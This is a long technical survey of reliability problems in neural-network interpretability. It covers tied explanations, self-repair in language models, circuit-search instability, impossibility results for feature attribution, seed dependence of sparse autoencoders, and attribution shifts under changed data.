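Ties between explanations have two sources. The first is underspecification, where the evidence is too limited to distinguish the candidates. Suppose the model is f = x₁ + x₂ and the two features are equal in every case we test. The formulas 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ then all fit perfectly, although they give the features very different credit. Analysts usually respond by restricting which explanations they allow. A penalty on the sum of squared weights selects x₁ + x₂, since 1² + 1² is less than 2². A penalty on the sum of absolute weights, as in LASSO, leaves all three formulas tied at 2. The squared penalty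 happens to pick the true model here, but it would pick the same formula if the true model were 2x₁.

In overdetermination, the network contains several sufficient causes, as the A-or-B network does. *The Dead Salmons* associates underspecification mainly with attribution and other predictive methods, and overdetermination mainly with removal experiments and circuit searches. It recommends a narrower class of explanations for underspecification and more varied interventions for overdetermination. The division isn't strict, because changing x₁ without x₂ would also settle the underspecified example. If some admissible explanation answers every query exactly, extra queries can remove its rivals but not add any. Narrowing the class of explanations also reduces ties, but it relies on an assumption that may be false.

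### Networks that compensate

Language models sometimes compensate for the loss of a component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training and so might train a network to compensate for missing parts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the effect across several model families and sizes when they removed single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, sometimes exceeding the removed head's original effect.

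A removal experiment can understate what a component does in the intact network. *The Dead Salmons* classifies the Hydra effect as overdetermination, while Mueller classifies it as preemption. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He also noted that when several components push towards the same answer, their effects often add up, so removing any one of them has a visible effect.

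A newer account makes compensation look even less like a choice between rival mechanisms. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect. Instead of just deleting this core signal, they set it to a range of strengths λ, where 1 is its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They then measured the contribution of other components r to the verdict, which within this range followed a straight line:

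$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Suppose own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3. In the intact model, the component contributes −2, which works against the verdict. With the core signal gone, it contributes 1. An experimenter who compares only these two states would see the component appear to compensate for the loss, although its contribution follows the same rule in both. Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths of the core signal predicted the contributions at two others fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

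If this account is right, one description with fixed coefficients fits the network both before and after the removal, so compensation alone does not show that two explanations are equally well supported. But Ahmad and colleagues chose components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule.

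*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides stronger evidence of interchangeable parts. Yavuz gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* with the intermediate answer Simba and the final answer Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character?"). This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, whereas overwriting 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Of the questions where overwriting all 12 changed the answer, 3 of 10 for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B had two subsets with no neuron in common that could each change it.

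The subsets need not be separate mechanisms, though. The neurons' effects were close to additive, so many different combinations of neurons can shift the score enough to overturn the right answer. If four neurons each shift the score by 2 and the right answer leads by 3, any two will overturn it, so two subsets can have no neurons in common. If it leads by 5, three neurons are necessary, and any two groups of three must overlap. Yavuz found this pattern. Non-overlapping subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4, and in 4 of 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split deserves little weight.

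### Counting every explanation of a small network

Proving that a task is not identifiable requires two explanations that pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) produced such explanations in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by training networks small enough for a computer to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

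They searched in two ways. The first started with circuits. They ran each part of the network on its own, kept the parts that always gave the right output, and then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 535.8 readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The second search started with a logical formula for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They tested each match by activation patching, checking that the output changed as the formula predicted. They tried only two formulas, but 159 matches passed every test, including at least one for each formula.

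The number of explanations rose quickly with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the formula-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one formula match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on more gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

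These counts establish non-identifiability under the criteria used, but they do not show that each network contains thousands of rival mechanisms. The circuit-first test is lenient, because a circuit only has to give the right answer for four combinations of inputs. Some formulas are also restatements of each other. In one XOR network, the matches included "at least one input is on, and not both" and "it is not the case that both or neither are on". These are logically equivalent, and the same neurons carried them, with on and off swapped. But either of two neurons could represent "at least one", so the location of that step was ambiguous even for a single formula.

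Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these toy models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for it to persist. The number of possible circuits grows very quickly with the size of the network, and there are already about 10 billion ways to choose 10 components out of 50. Among so many circuits, some that share few components will have almost the same total effect on the output. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, the small difference between them won't change the prediction. This proves that such circuits exist, but not that they would still agree under further interventions.

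Experiments conflict on whether different circuits for the same task are interchangeable in function. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the inputs while keeping the task the same, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found circuits that differed in structure but were interchangeable in function. *Explanation Multiplicity* tested its own circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. If circuits are interchangeable, they may be partial descriptions of one mechanism, in which case a change from one to another matters much less.

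### A theorem about Shapley values and integrated gradients

Very different models can also receive the same attribution. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a result of this kind for every method that is complete and, in their sense, linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and the standard SHAP values have both properties.

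Suppose a user wants to know how the output responds when feature j moves by up to δ from its present value. The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of interest.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour under consideration inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

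Now take any two possible behaviours, for instance "the output rises" and "the output falls", and any rule for choosing between them from the attribution. Let the rule's sensitivity be its chance of recognising the second behaviour, and its specificity the chance of recognising the first, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both.

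Suppose two models each take one feature, with input x = 1, baseline 0, and a range of interest from 0.8 to 1.2. Completeness requires each model's score to equal f(1) − f(0). In the range of interest, the first model is f(z) = z, which rises, and the second is f(z) = 2 − z, which falls. Both output 1 at the input. If both also output 0.5 at the baseline, with a straight line joining that point to the range, each gets a score of 0.5. The user therefore can't tell from the score whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output. We could also give the rising model any score by changing only its output at the baseline.

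This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues checked it on networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

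The theorem leaves several routes open. For linear models, standard methods recover the behaviour exactly. If the change is small enough, the input gradient answers the sensitivity question perfectly. Knowledge of the data or the training procedure might narrow the class of models until the second assumption fails. A user can also skip the attribution and query the model. If the output's slope never exceeds L, a feature that moves the output by ε somewhere must affect it over a stretch of values about 2ε/L wide. For a single feature and n random checks in a range of width δ, the chance of detecting this is

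$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n}$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five checks give a 92% chance. The number of evaluations needed rises steeply when features can act together, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten features.

The theorem shows that these scores are the wrong evidence for a common kind of conclusion, because they measure something other than what the conclusion is about. It does not show that the model's local behaviour is unidentifiable, since direct queries can identify it. Nor does it show that one model has several correct Shapley values for a given baseline.

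### Instability without ties, and ties without instability

A method that chooses arbitrarily among tied explanations may well be unstable, but instability alone is poor evidence of a tie because sampling noise or a sharp bend in the model's function can also cause it.

*The Dead Salmons* draws a stronger conclusion from such cases. Dombrowski and colleagues altered images so that the explanation map changed while the output stayed the same, and *The Dead Salmons* cites the two maps as explanations that fit equally well but differ greatly in content. This holds only if the map is meant to account for the output alone, whereas a gradient map measures the slopes of the output with respect to the input.

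An attribution can be stable and still be tied with another. A circuit search that always tests components in alphabetical order will return {B} for the A-or-B network every time, so a stability test won't detect the tie, even though the evidence supports {A} just as well. Researchers can establish a tie only by fixing the queries and the error measure and then finding a second explanation that has the same error.

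### Realism, simplicity and better experiments

Realists about mechanisms reply that a network implements some definite algorithm, whether or not our present evidence reveals it. The A-or-B network partly supports them, because it has a complete and correct description, and the ambiguity arose from asking for only a partial one. *The Dead Salmons* accepts that there may be a true algorithm, but points out that a realist still needs evidence that singles it out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, and that coarser descriptions can be faithful too. Realists can accept all of these descriptions as true at different levels. They have more trouble with conflicting explanations at the same level, which Méloux and colleagues set out to find.

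Others would choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. This helps when one candidate is much simpler than the rest, but {A} and {B} are equally simple, and a preference for simplicity rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that survives the interventions. Méloux and colleagues also ask why one extra neuron should be enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation. In their experiments, sparsity did not identify a single explanation.

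The hope for better methods has more support. Mueller recommends activating components that are off as well as removing those that are on. In the A-or-B network with the input off, switching on either component turns on the output, so this test finds both. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for hidden backups by disabling a set of attention heads and then measuring how much more each remaining head matters. In 11 of 12 held-out tests, this measure correlated positively with the repair that the heads actually performed. Such experiments can distinguish between attributions that single removals cannot, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will be enough. Many formula matches passed even the demanding patching tests of Méloux and colleagues.

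Another option is to accept that several explanations fit equally well. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of networks might likewise only need to support prediction and control. Even then, a user has to know about the alternatives. An engineer who wants to stop the output of the A-or-B network, and has seen only the circuit {A}, will switch off A and find that B keeps the output on.

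## Instability in circuits and internal features of language models

Searches for circuits in language models often return a different circuit when the prompts or settings change. The cause may be a tie, as in the A-or-B network, noise in the scores, or a real difference in how the model handles different prompts. Researchers can rule out approximation error by computing patching scores exactly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues compare exact scores with common approximations, then trace the variation through to the final circuits.

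### From patching scores to a circuit

A circuit search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers (the feed-forward layers between the attention layers). Each edge carries the output of one node to a later one. The exact score of an edge is its activation-patching score for one pair of prompts. Méloux and colleagues count two model runs for every edge and prompt. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges, so 100 prompts would take about 6.5 million runs.

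Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the same quantity from a slope:

$$\hat S(e) = \nabla_{M_e} Y(x)\cdot\big(M_e(x_{\text{corr}}) - M_e(x)\big)$$

As in the exact formula, M_e is the edge's activation, x_corr is the altered prompt and Y is the output measure. The gradient is the slope of Y with respect to M_e, and one backward pass gives it for every edge. The estimate is exact if Y changes linearly between the two activations.

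EAP's estimate can be far off if the slope changes between the original and altered inputs. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1.01, 1.00), with (0, 0) as the altered input, the exact score of x₁ is −0.01, because the maximum stays at 1.00 once x₁ falls below 1.00. EAP multiplies a slope of 1 by a change of −1.01 and gets −1.01, which is about a hundred times too large.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the original and the altered state. One version moves the whole input step by step, and another moves the internal activations. A variant that needs less computation averages the slope at only the two endpoints. In the example, moving both numbers towards zero together still gives −1.01, because x₁ stays larger throughout. Moving x₁ alone gives the correct −0.01.

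Researchers average each edge's scores over the prompts, then keep either the edges above a cut-off or a fixed number of top edges. They may also require the selected edges to connect. This selection turns continuous averages into a binary decision about whether each edge belongs to the circuit.

### How much the exact scores vary

Méloux and colleagues computed exact edge scores for GPT-2 small on two tasks. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model must complete a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave the bag to" with "Anna". In the Greater-Than task, it must name a year later than the one in the prompt. For many edges, the coefficient of variation across prompts (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was about 0.5. With EAP, it often exceeded 1.

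The exact scores involve no approximation or random draws, so their variation comes from the model and from the altered prompts the researchers chose. An edge with a mean effect of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05 matters more for some prompts than for others. Méloux and colleagues call the causal effect a "volatile random variable", but only the choice of prompt is random, since each prompt has one fixed exact score. The variation is an error only if someone claimed that a single circuit with fixed strengths serves all the prompts.

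The size of the variation also depends on the experiment, even when the function and inputs are the same. For max(x₁, x₂) at the inputs (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01), the noising scores of x₁ are −0.01 and 0, which gives a coefficient of variation of 1. The denoising scores are 1.01 and 1.00, which gives a coefficient of about 0.005.

The higher coefficient for EAP is harder to interpret because EAP's scores generally had smaller means and smaller standard deviations than the exact ones. If an edge's exact scores have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and its EAP scores have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the coefficient rises from 0.5 to 1.5 even though the EAP scores vary less in absolute terms. Shrinking every score by the same factor would leave the coefficient unchanged, so EAP must be distorting the scores in some other way, but the coefficient doesn't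 measure how much. Subtracting the exact score from the EAP score on each prompt would measure the distortion. It would also reveal any systematic error, which using more prompts can't remove. In the max example, for instance, EAP would overstate x₁ at every input where x₁ is slightly larger.

All of this evidence comes from one small model and two tasks. Méloux and colleagues had only approximate scores for the larger models in their study, so their results don't show how much of the variation in those models would remain if the scores were computed exactly.

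### How a cut-off magnifies small errors

Averaging over prompts reduces the uncertainty in a score. With n independent prompts, the standard error of the mean, as a share of the mean, is

$$\frac{\text{SE}}{|\mu|} = \frac{\text{CV}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where CV is the coefficient of variation. For 100 prompts, a coefficient of 0.5 gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and a coefficient of 1.5 gives 15%. Errors of 5% would be acceptable in most measurements, yet they can change a circuit a good deal.

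Suppose half of the candidate edges have a true mean score of 1.05, the other half have 0.95, and the cut-off is 1.00. Without noise, every search returns the stronger half. With a standard error of 0.05, each stronger edge gets into the circuit about 84% of the time and each weaker one about 16%. Two searches on separate sets of 100 prompts would have an expected overlap (Jaccard index) of about 0.58. With a standard error of 0.15, the overlap would be about 0.36. As with rankings of features, noise lowers the overlap this much only because the true scores are close together.

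The low overlap in this example is estimator error, even though most of the underlying variation comes from the model. Even if each prompt's score is exact, the mean of 100 scores will differ slightly from the population mean. Using more prompts reduces this error. With 400 prompts and a coefficient of 0.5, the expected overlap rises to about 0.91.

### Circuits from resampled and new prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured the overlap in practice with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions. Besides IOI and Greater-Than, they used subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They ran the search on 100 bootstrap resamples of each dataset, on newly generated datasets, and on paraphrased prompts (except for subject-verb agreement). These are the average overlaps between pairs of circuits:

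| Task and model | Resampled | New prompts | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
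| Average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

The perfect scores for GPT-2 small on agreement come from a circuit with a single edge, which can vary little. Without that row, the average under resampling falls to 0.50. For the five rows with values in all three columns, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

New prompts changed the circuits less than resampling the original prompts did, which is odd. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than to sampling noise. But a new dataset of the same size also has sampling noise, so we would expect its circuits to agree no better than bootstrap circuits. The two conditions seem to differ in some other way. For IOI in Llama, the circuits from resampled data disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, while those from new datasets disagreed on only 15%. The 0.79 figure is therefore weak evidence that circuits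 are robust to new data.

Circuits with an average overlap near 0.56 could still share a fixed set of edges. For example, if every circuit contained the same 10 edges, plus each of 20 borderline edges with a probability of one half, two circuits would share 15 edges on average and cover 25 between them. Their overlap would be about 0.6, even though the fixed edges made up half of each circuit on average. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a measure giving more weight to important edges might reveal such a stable core.

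They also found that the overlaps for GPT-2 small sometimes cluster around several values. The clusters could mean that several distinct circuits fit equally well, or that a few borderline edges are included or excluded together. They do not treat instability as proof of non-identifiability.

### Changing the settings

Changing the analysis can alter a circuit more than changing the prompts does. For Greater-Than in the instruction-trained Llama, Méloux and colleagues ran seven configurations of the analysis and compared each resulting circuit with the most typical one, which had 28 edges. One configuration combined scores by their median instead of their sum, and took the replacement activations from an altered prompt instead of an average. Its circuit had 10 edges and shared three with the typical circuit (an overlap of 0.086). Yet the two circuits were about equally faithful, disagreeing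 with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts.

Some of the lowest overlaps are misleading, however, because the circuits differ so much in size. For IOI in the base Llama model, averaging the slopes at the two end points gave a circuit of 448 edges, while the typical circuit had seven. Their overlap was only 0.016, which means that the large circuit contained all seven edges of the small one and the low overlap was due entirely to the difference in size.

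These configurations also do not all have the same estimand, since they differ in how they summarise the scores and in what they replace activations with. Only a switch between approximations of the same score, such as from EAP to EAP-IG, tests estimator error. In a further experiment, Méloux and colleagues created the altered prompts by adding random noise to the word representations, at nine strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the noise strength, and the overlaps varied most around 0.2. Méloux and colleagues say that a different strength amounts to a different experimental question.

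Varying several of these choices at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits. Only a handful of edges appeared in more than 80% of them. But together the circuits used 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, whereas 330 random circuits of only ten edges each would have used about 3,100. The circuits therefore differ in which edges they include from a small pool, while nearly all of the model's edges appear in none of them.

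### A minimum overlap of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples, and they say researchers whose circuits fall short should report this as a caveat. The standard is strict because two circuits of equal size must share about 89% of their edges to reach 0.8. With 20 edges each, they may differ in at most two. In the table above, only the single-edge circuit passes under resampling.

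Reporting the overlap is useful because it takes little work and discourages readers from trusting one search. The fixed minimum is harder to defend. A circuit can fail because many edges of similar strength lie near the cut-off, which is a fact about the model, and it can pass because the researchers used more prompts or chose a tiny circuit. The threshold also doesn't measure faithfulness. On new agreement prompts, the Llama circuits had an average overlap of 0.80, yet they disagreed with the full model on 77% of prompts.

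Reporting how often each edge appears across the resamples would be more informative. A reader could then distinguish circuits that share a fixed core of edges and differ in the rest from circuits with few edges common to all of them, even if both sets had an average overlap of 0.6. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that future methods might return a probability distribution over circuits instead of a single circuit.

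### Keeping only the stable edges

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn the frequency of each component into a selection rule. They delete a random share of the examples, run an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the final circuit only if the search includes it in more than a set share τ of the runs, allowing for sampling error. They prove that the components selected in this way stay in the circuit if someone adds, removes or swaps up to r examples, where

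$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

and p_del is the probability of deleting an example. With their settings for images, τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.6, r is 1. Larger datasets tolerate more deletion and allow larger values, up to 59. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

On GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched the 100% accuracy of the best EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges for IOI, 38% fewer for a harder version of IOI, and 75% fewer for Greater-Than. Many of the unstable edges were therefore unnecessary for the task. In an image network, certification mostly removed neurons that responded to things that appear alongside the object, such as hands and wrists in the case of digital watches.

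The circuits are stable partly by construction, because the method discards whatever is unstable. It could also discard something essential. If a search of the A-or-B network picked A in half of the runs and B in the other half, neither would reach 95%, and the certified circuit would contain neither. The accuracy figures suggest that this did not happen in the three language tasks, but it remains a risk for any model with interchangeable parts.

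Some newer attribution methods are themselves trained, so their results can depend on the random seed. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports results for one such method with three seeds on 12 combinations of task and model. The circuits' benchmark scores barely changed between seeds in most cases. The exception was a Llama model on a set of hard science questions, where the main seed scored 2.99 and the three seeds averaged 2.50. These scores measure only how well the circuits perform, so seeds with similar scores could still have produced circuits with different edges.

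### Circuits in models with up to 27 billion parameters

Circuit stability varies widely in larger models. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) traced the circuits behind the ratings that five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters gave when judging other texts. To test stability, they split the prompt pairs for each task into two random halves, traced a circuit on each half, and compared the top 100 edges. Over ten splits, the average overlap ranged from 22% to 78% depending on the model and the task, compared with less than 7% expected by chance.

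Both extremes come from rating Yelp reviews, with the same method and number of prompts. The overlap was 78% for Qwen2.5-14B and 22% for Gemma-3-12B, so the model clearly matters. Sampling noise matters too, because Gemma-3-12B's overlap rose to 47% when Feldhus and colleagues used all 500 pairs instead of 145. Even the full circuit explained little in this case, since restoring its edges brought back almost none of the model's rating behaviour.

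The larger Gemma-3-27B had lower overlaps than Gemma-3-12B on some tasks. For judging whether one sentence follows from another, its overlap was 31%, compared with 65% for Gemma-3-12B. Feldhus and colleagues think the larger model has several equivalent pathways, and that different halves of the data pick out different ones. In support, they point out that on other tasks about two-thirds of the larger model's components still overlapped, even where the edges between them changed. This evidence is suggestive, but they did not test whether the pathways are interchangeable.

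Part of this instability may have a simpler explanation, which is that small errors can easily reorder unnecessary edges. On one preference task in Gemma-3-27B, the top 100 edges from the two halves overlapped by only 29%, but restoring just five edges recovered nearly all of the rating behaviour, so most of the 100 were unnecessary.

Feldhus and colleagues also compared the effect of changing a prompt's wording with the variation between split halves of the data. In Qwen2.5-7B, circuits traced with a reworded instruction overlapped the originals by 67% to 75% at the top 200 edges, about as much as circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped each other, so rewording added little to the sampling noise. Renaming the labels in the prompt, for instance from "Sentence:" to "Input:", lowered the overlap further, to between 42% and 56%. Without the split-half comparison, a reader might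 have attributed the whole difference in both cases to the wording.

### Retraining only the tool

Heads, layers and edges are fixed parts of a network, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore analyse a model with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and rewrites each of the model's activations h as a combination of a few of them:

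$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Each d_i is a direction, or internal feature, and z_i is its strength. Most of the z_i are zero. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. The autoencoder's training starts from random weights, so researchers can retrain it from new random weights while keeping the language model and the data fixed. Any change in the features then comes from the autoencoder.

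In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders of about 32,000 features each on Pythia-160M, a small language model, using the same data in the same order but different random seeds. Each feature has one vector in the encoder, which detects features, and another in the decoder, which rebuilds the activation. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximize average cosine similarity, separately for each kind of vector. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. The two autoencoders shared only 42% of their features, and the figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder appeared in none of the other eight.

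Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, so one training run probably misses interpretable features that another would find. The share of features that matched across runs fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

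Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They trained several types of autoencoder on the same model and found an agreement of 0.80 for the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active at a time. This figure is the average similarity of all matched pairs, so it can't be compared directly with the 42%. If 70% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.97 and the rest only 0.40, the average would be 0.80.

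The measure explains only part of the difference. About 83% of the pairs in Song and colleagues' results had a similarity above 0.58, so their dictionaries probably did agree more. Song and colleagues used half as many features, studied a different part of the model, and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Their result shows what careful tuning can achieve, but most published dictionaries were not tuned for agreement. The two papers' findings on TopK also conflict. Paulo and Belrose found it more dependent on the seed than the older ReLU type.

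Agreement depends strongly on how often a feature is active. Song and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.51 for the rarest features and 0.96 for the most common. An auditor looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour would therefore rely on the least reproducible features in the dictionary.

Song and colleagues also derive conditions under which every run must find the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its features. Each activation must be an exact combination of at most k features, the data must cover enough of these combinations, and no two of them can produce the same activation. Real activations are unlikely to meet these conditions exactly. In artificial data with 80 true features, dictionaries with room for 160 had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features but only 0.77 to one another. With spare room, different runs can represent the same true feature differently.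 Low agreement between two dictionaries therefore doesn't prove that either has missed the structure in the data.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the most detailed account of what the unstable features are. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared, counting a match when decoder similarity was at least 0.7. Features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but few were close to that figure. Many reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

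Deleting four times as many unstable features as stable ones did less damage to both the reconstructed activations and GPT-2's predictions. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation. But each run's unstable features, taken together, covered much the same region of the activation space as those of other runs. Two sets of features can do this even when no individual features match. For example, four perpendicular axes can span the same four-dimensional space as four other perpendicular directions, each with a similarity of 0.5, in absolute value, to every axis. The two sets would share no features under the 0.7 rule.

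The instability in such a region comes from which directions the autoencoder learns. If no set of directions fits the activations best, a better training procedure could make every run learn the same set, but using that set would still be a convention. Gerasimov and colleagues show that pooling features from several runs and keeping those that recur most often gives a more stable dictionary, which reconstructs the activations nearly as well as an ordinary one.

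### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs combine circuits with features learned by transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the usual construction. The researcher replaces the MLP layers with transcoders, adds a term for their error on that prompt, and traces the effect of each active feature on the model's next word. To save memory, the software follows only the most influential features, 7,500 in this case, and researchers often prune the graph further before examining it. Nodes near these cut-offs can appear or disappear for the same reason as borderline edges in a circuit.

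Each graph explains a single prompt, so some variation between prompts is expected. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, built graphs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B that explain how strongly the model represents a concept such as toxicity or sentiment, rather than which word it predicts next. Across 100 prompts per concept, the graphs differed at the periphery but shared a core. The features that best predicted the strength of the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature.

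Part of that recurrence comes from how Palit and colleagues chose the features, since a feature that rarely appears can hardly predict much across 100 prompts. A feature can also recur without representing the concept. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was equally active for positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detects the type of text rather than sentiment.

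Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller change in *Prompt PerturbAItions* by adding one irrelevant word to a question. They compared the graphs for science questions with and without the extra word in three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They called the quarter of features whose activation varied least across the added words "core", and the quarter that varied most "variant". When they added a random word such as "banana", the average activation of the variant features rose by 155%. The average for the core features fell by 32%, but this fall was not statistically significant. They suggest that irrelevant words divert computation from stable reasoning to features sensitive to wording.

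The evidence for this is weak. The variant features were defined by how much they vary, so a large change in them is unsurprising. Some of the most active features responded to the added word, which a faithful graph should show. The models' answers often changed too, and instability is evidence against the method only if the model's behaviour has hardly changed. Random words lowered accuracy in all seven models tested, significantly in six, and Gemma-2-2B's accuracy fell from 24% to 16% when it had to answer in a single token. With free-form answers, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

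Both studies kept the transcoders fixed, so they can't show how much a graph depends on the transcoders' training. The results for sparse autoencoders are concerning because transcoders also learn a dictionary from random starting weights. A feature in one graph might be missing from a graph of the same prompt built with retrained transcoders, and repeating the analysis with the original transcoders would not reveal this.

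## Distribution shift: changed data or inputs made by the method

Circuits often change when researchers change the prompts. New prompts are a mild form of distribution shift, a difference between the data on which people trained or studied a model and the data it now meets. Reports that attributions fail under distribution shift can refer to three different situations:

- The real data have changed, and a fixed model now relies on other features.
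- The attribution method has created unrealistic inputs itself by masking features.
- A researcher has given a component a meaning that fits one dataset but not another.

The model's weights stay the same in all three, but a changed attribution means something different in each.

### When the real data change

Li, Qiao and colleagues (*Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, 2023) trained networks to recognise animals in photographs from three camera traps and tested them on photographs from a fourth. To measure the fidelity of a Grad-CAM heat map, they blurred the image, restored its pixels in order of their scores, and recorded how quickly the network's confidence returned. With ordinary training, fidelity averaged 0.778 at familiar locations and 0.584 at the new one. They also tried two training methods designed to cope with shift, and fidelity fell from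 0.742 to 0.597 with one and from 0.612 to 0.520 with the other.

Li and colleagues conclude that explanations can be unreliable under shift even when the predictions are correct. For correct predictions, their evidence is a set of example images in which the maps highlight tree branches as well as the animal. The fidelity averages combine correct and incorrect predictions, and the ordinary network's accuracy at new locations was only 46.1%. The blurred images are also unlike real photographs, so part of the fall in fidelity could come from the measurement.

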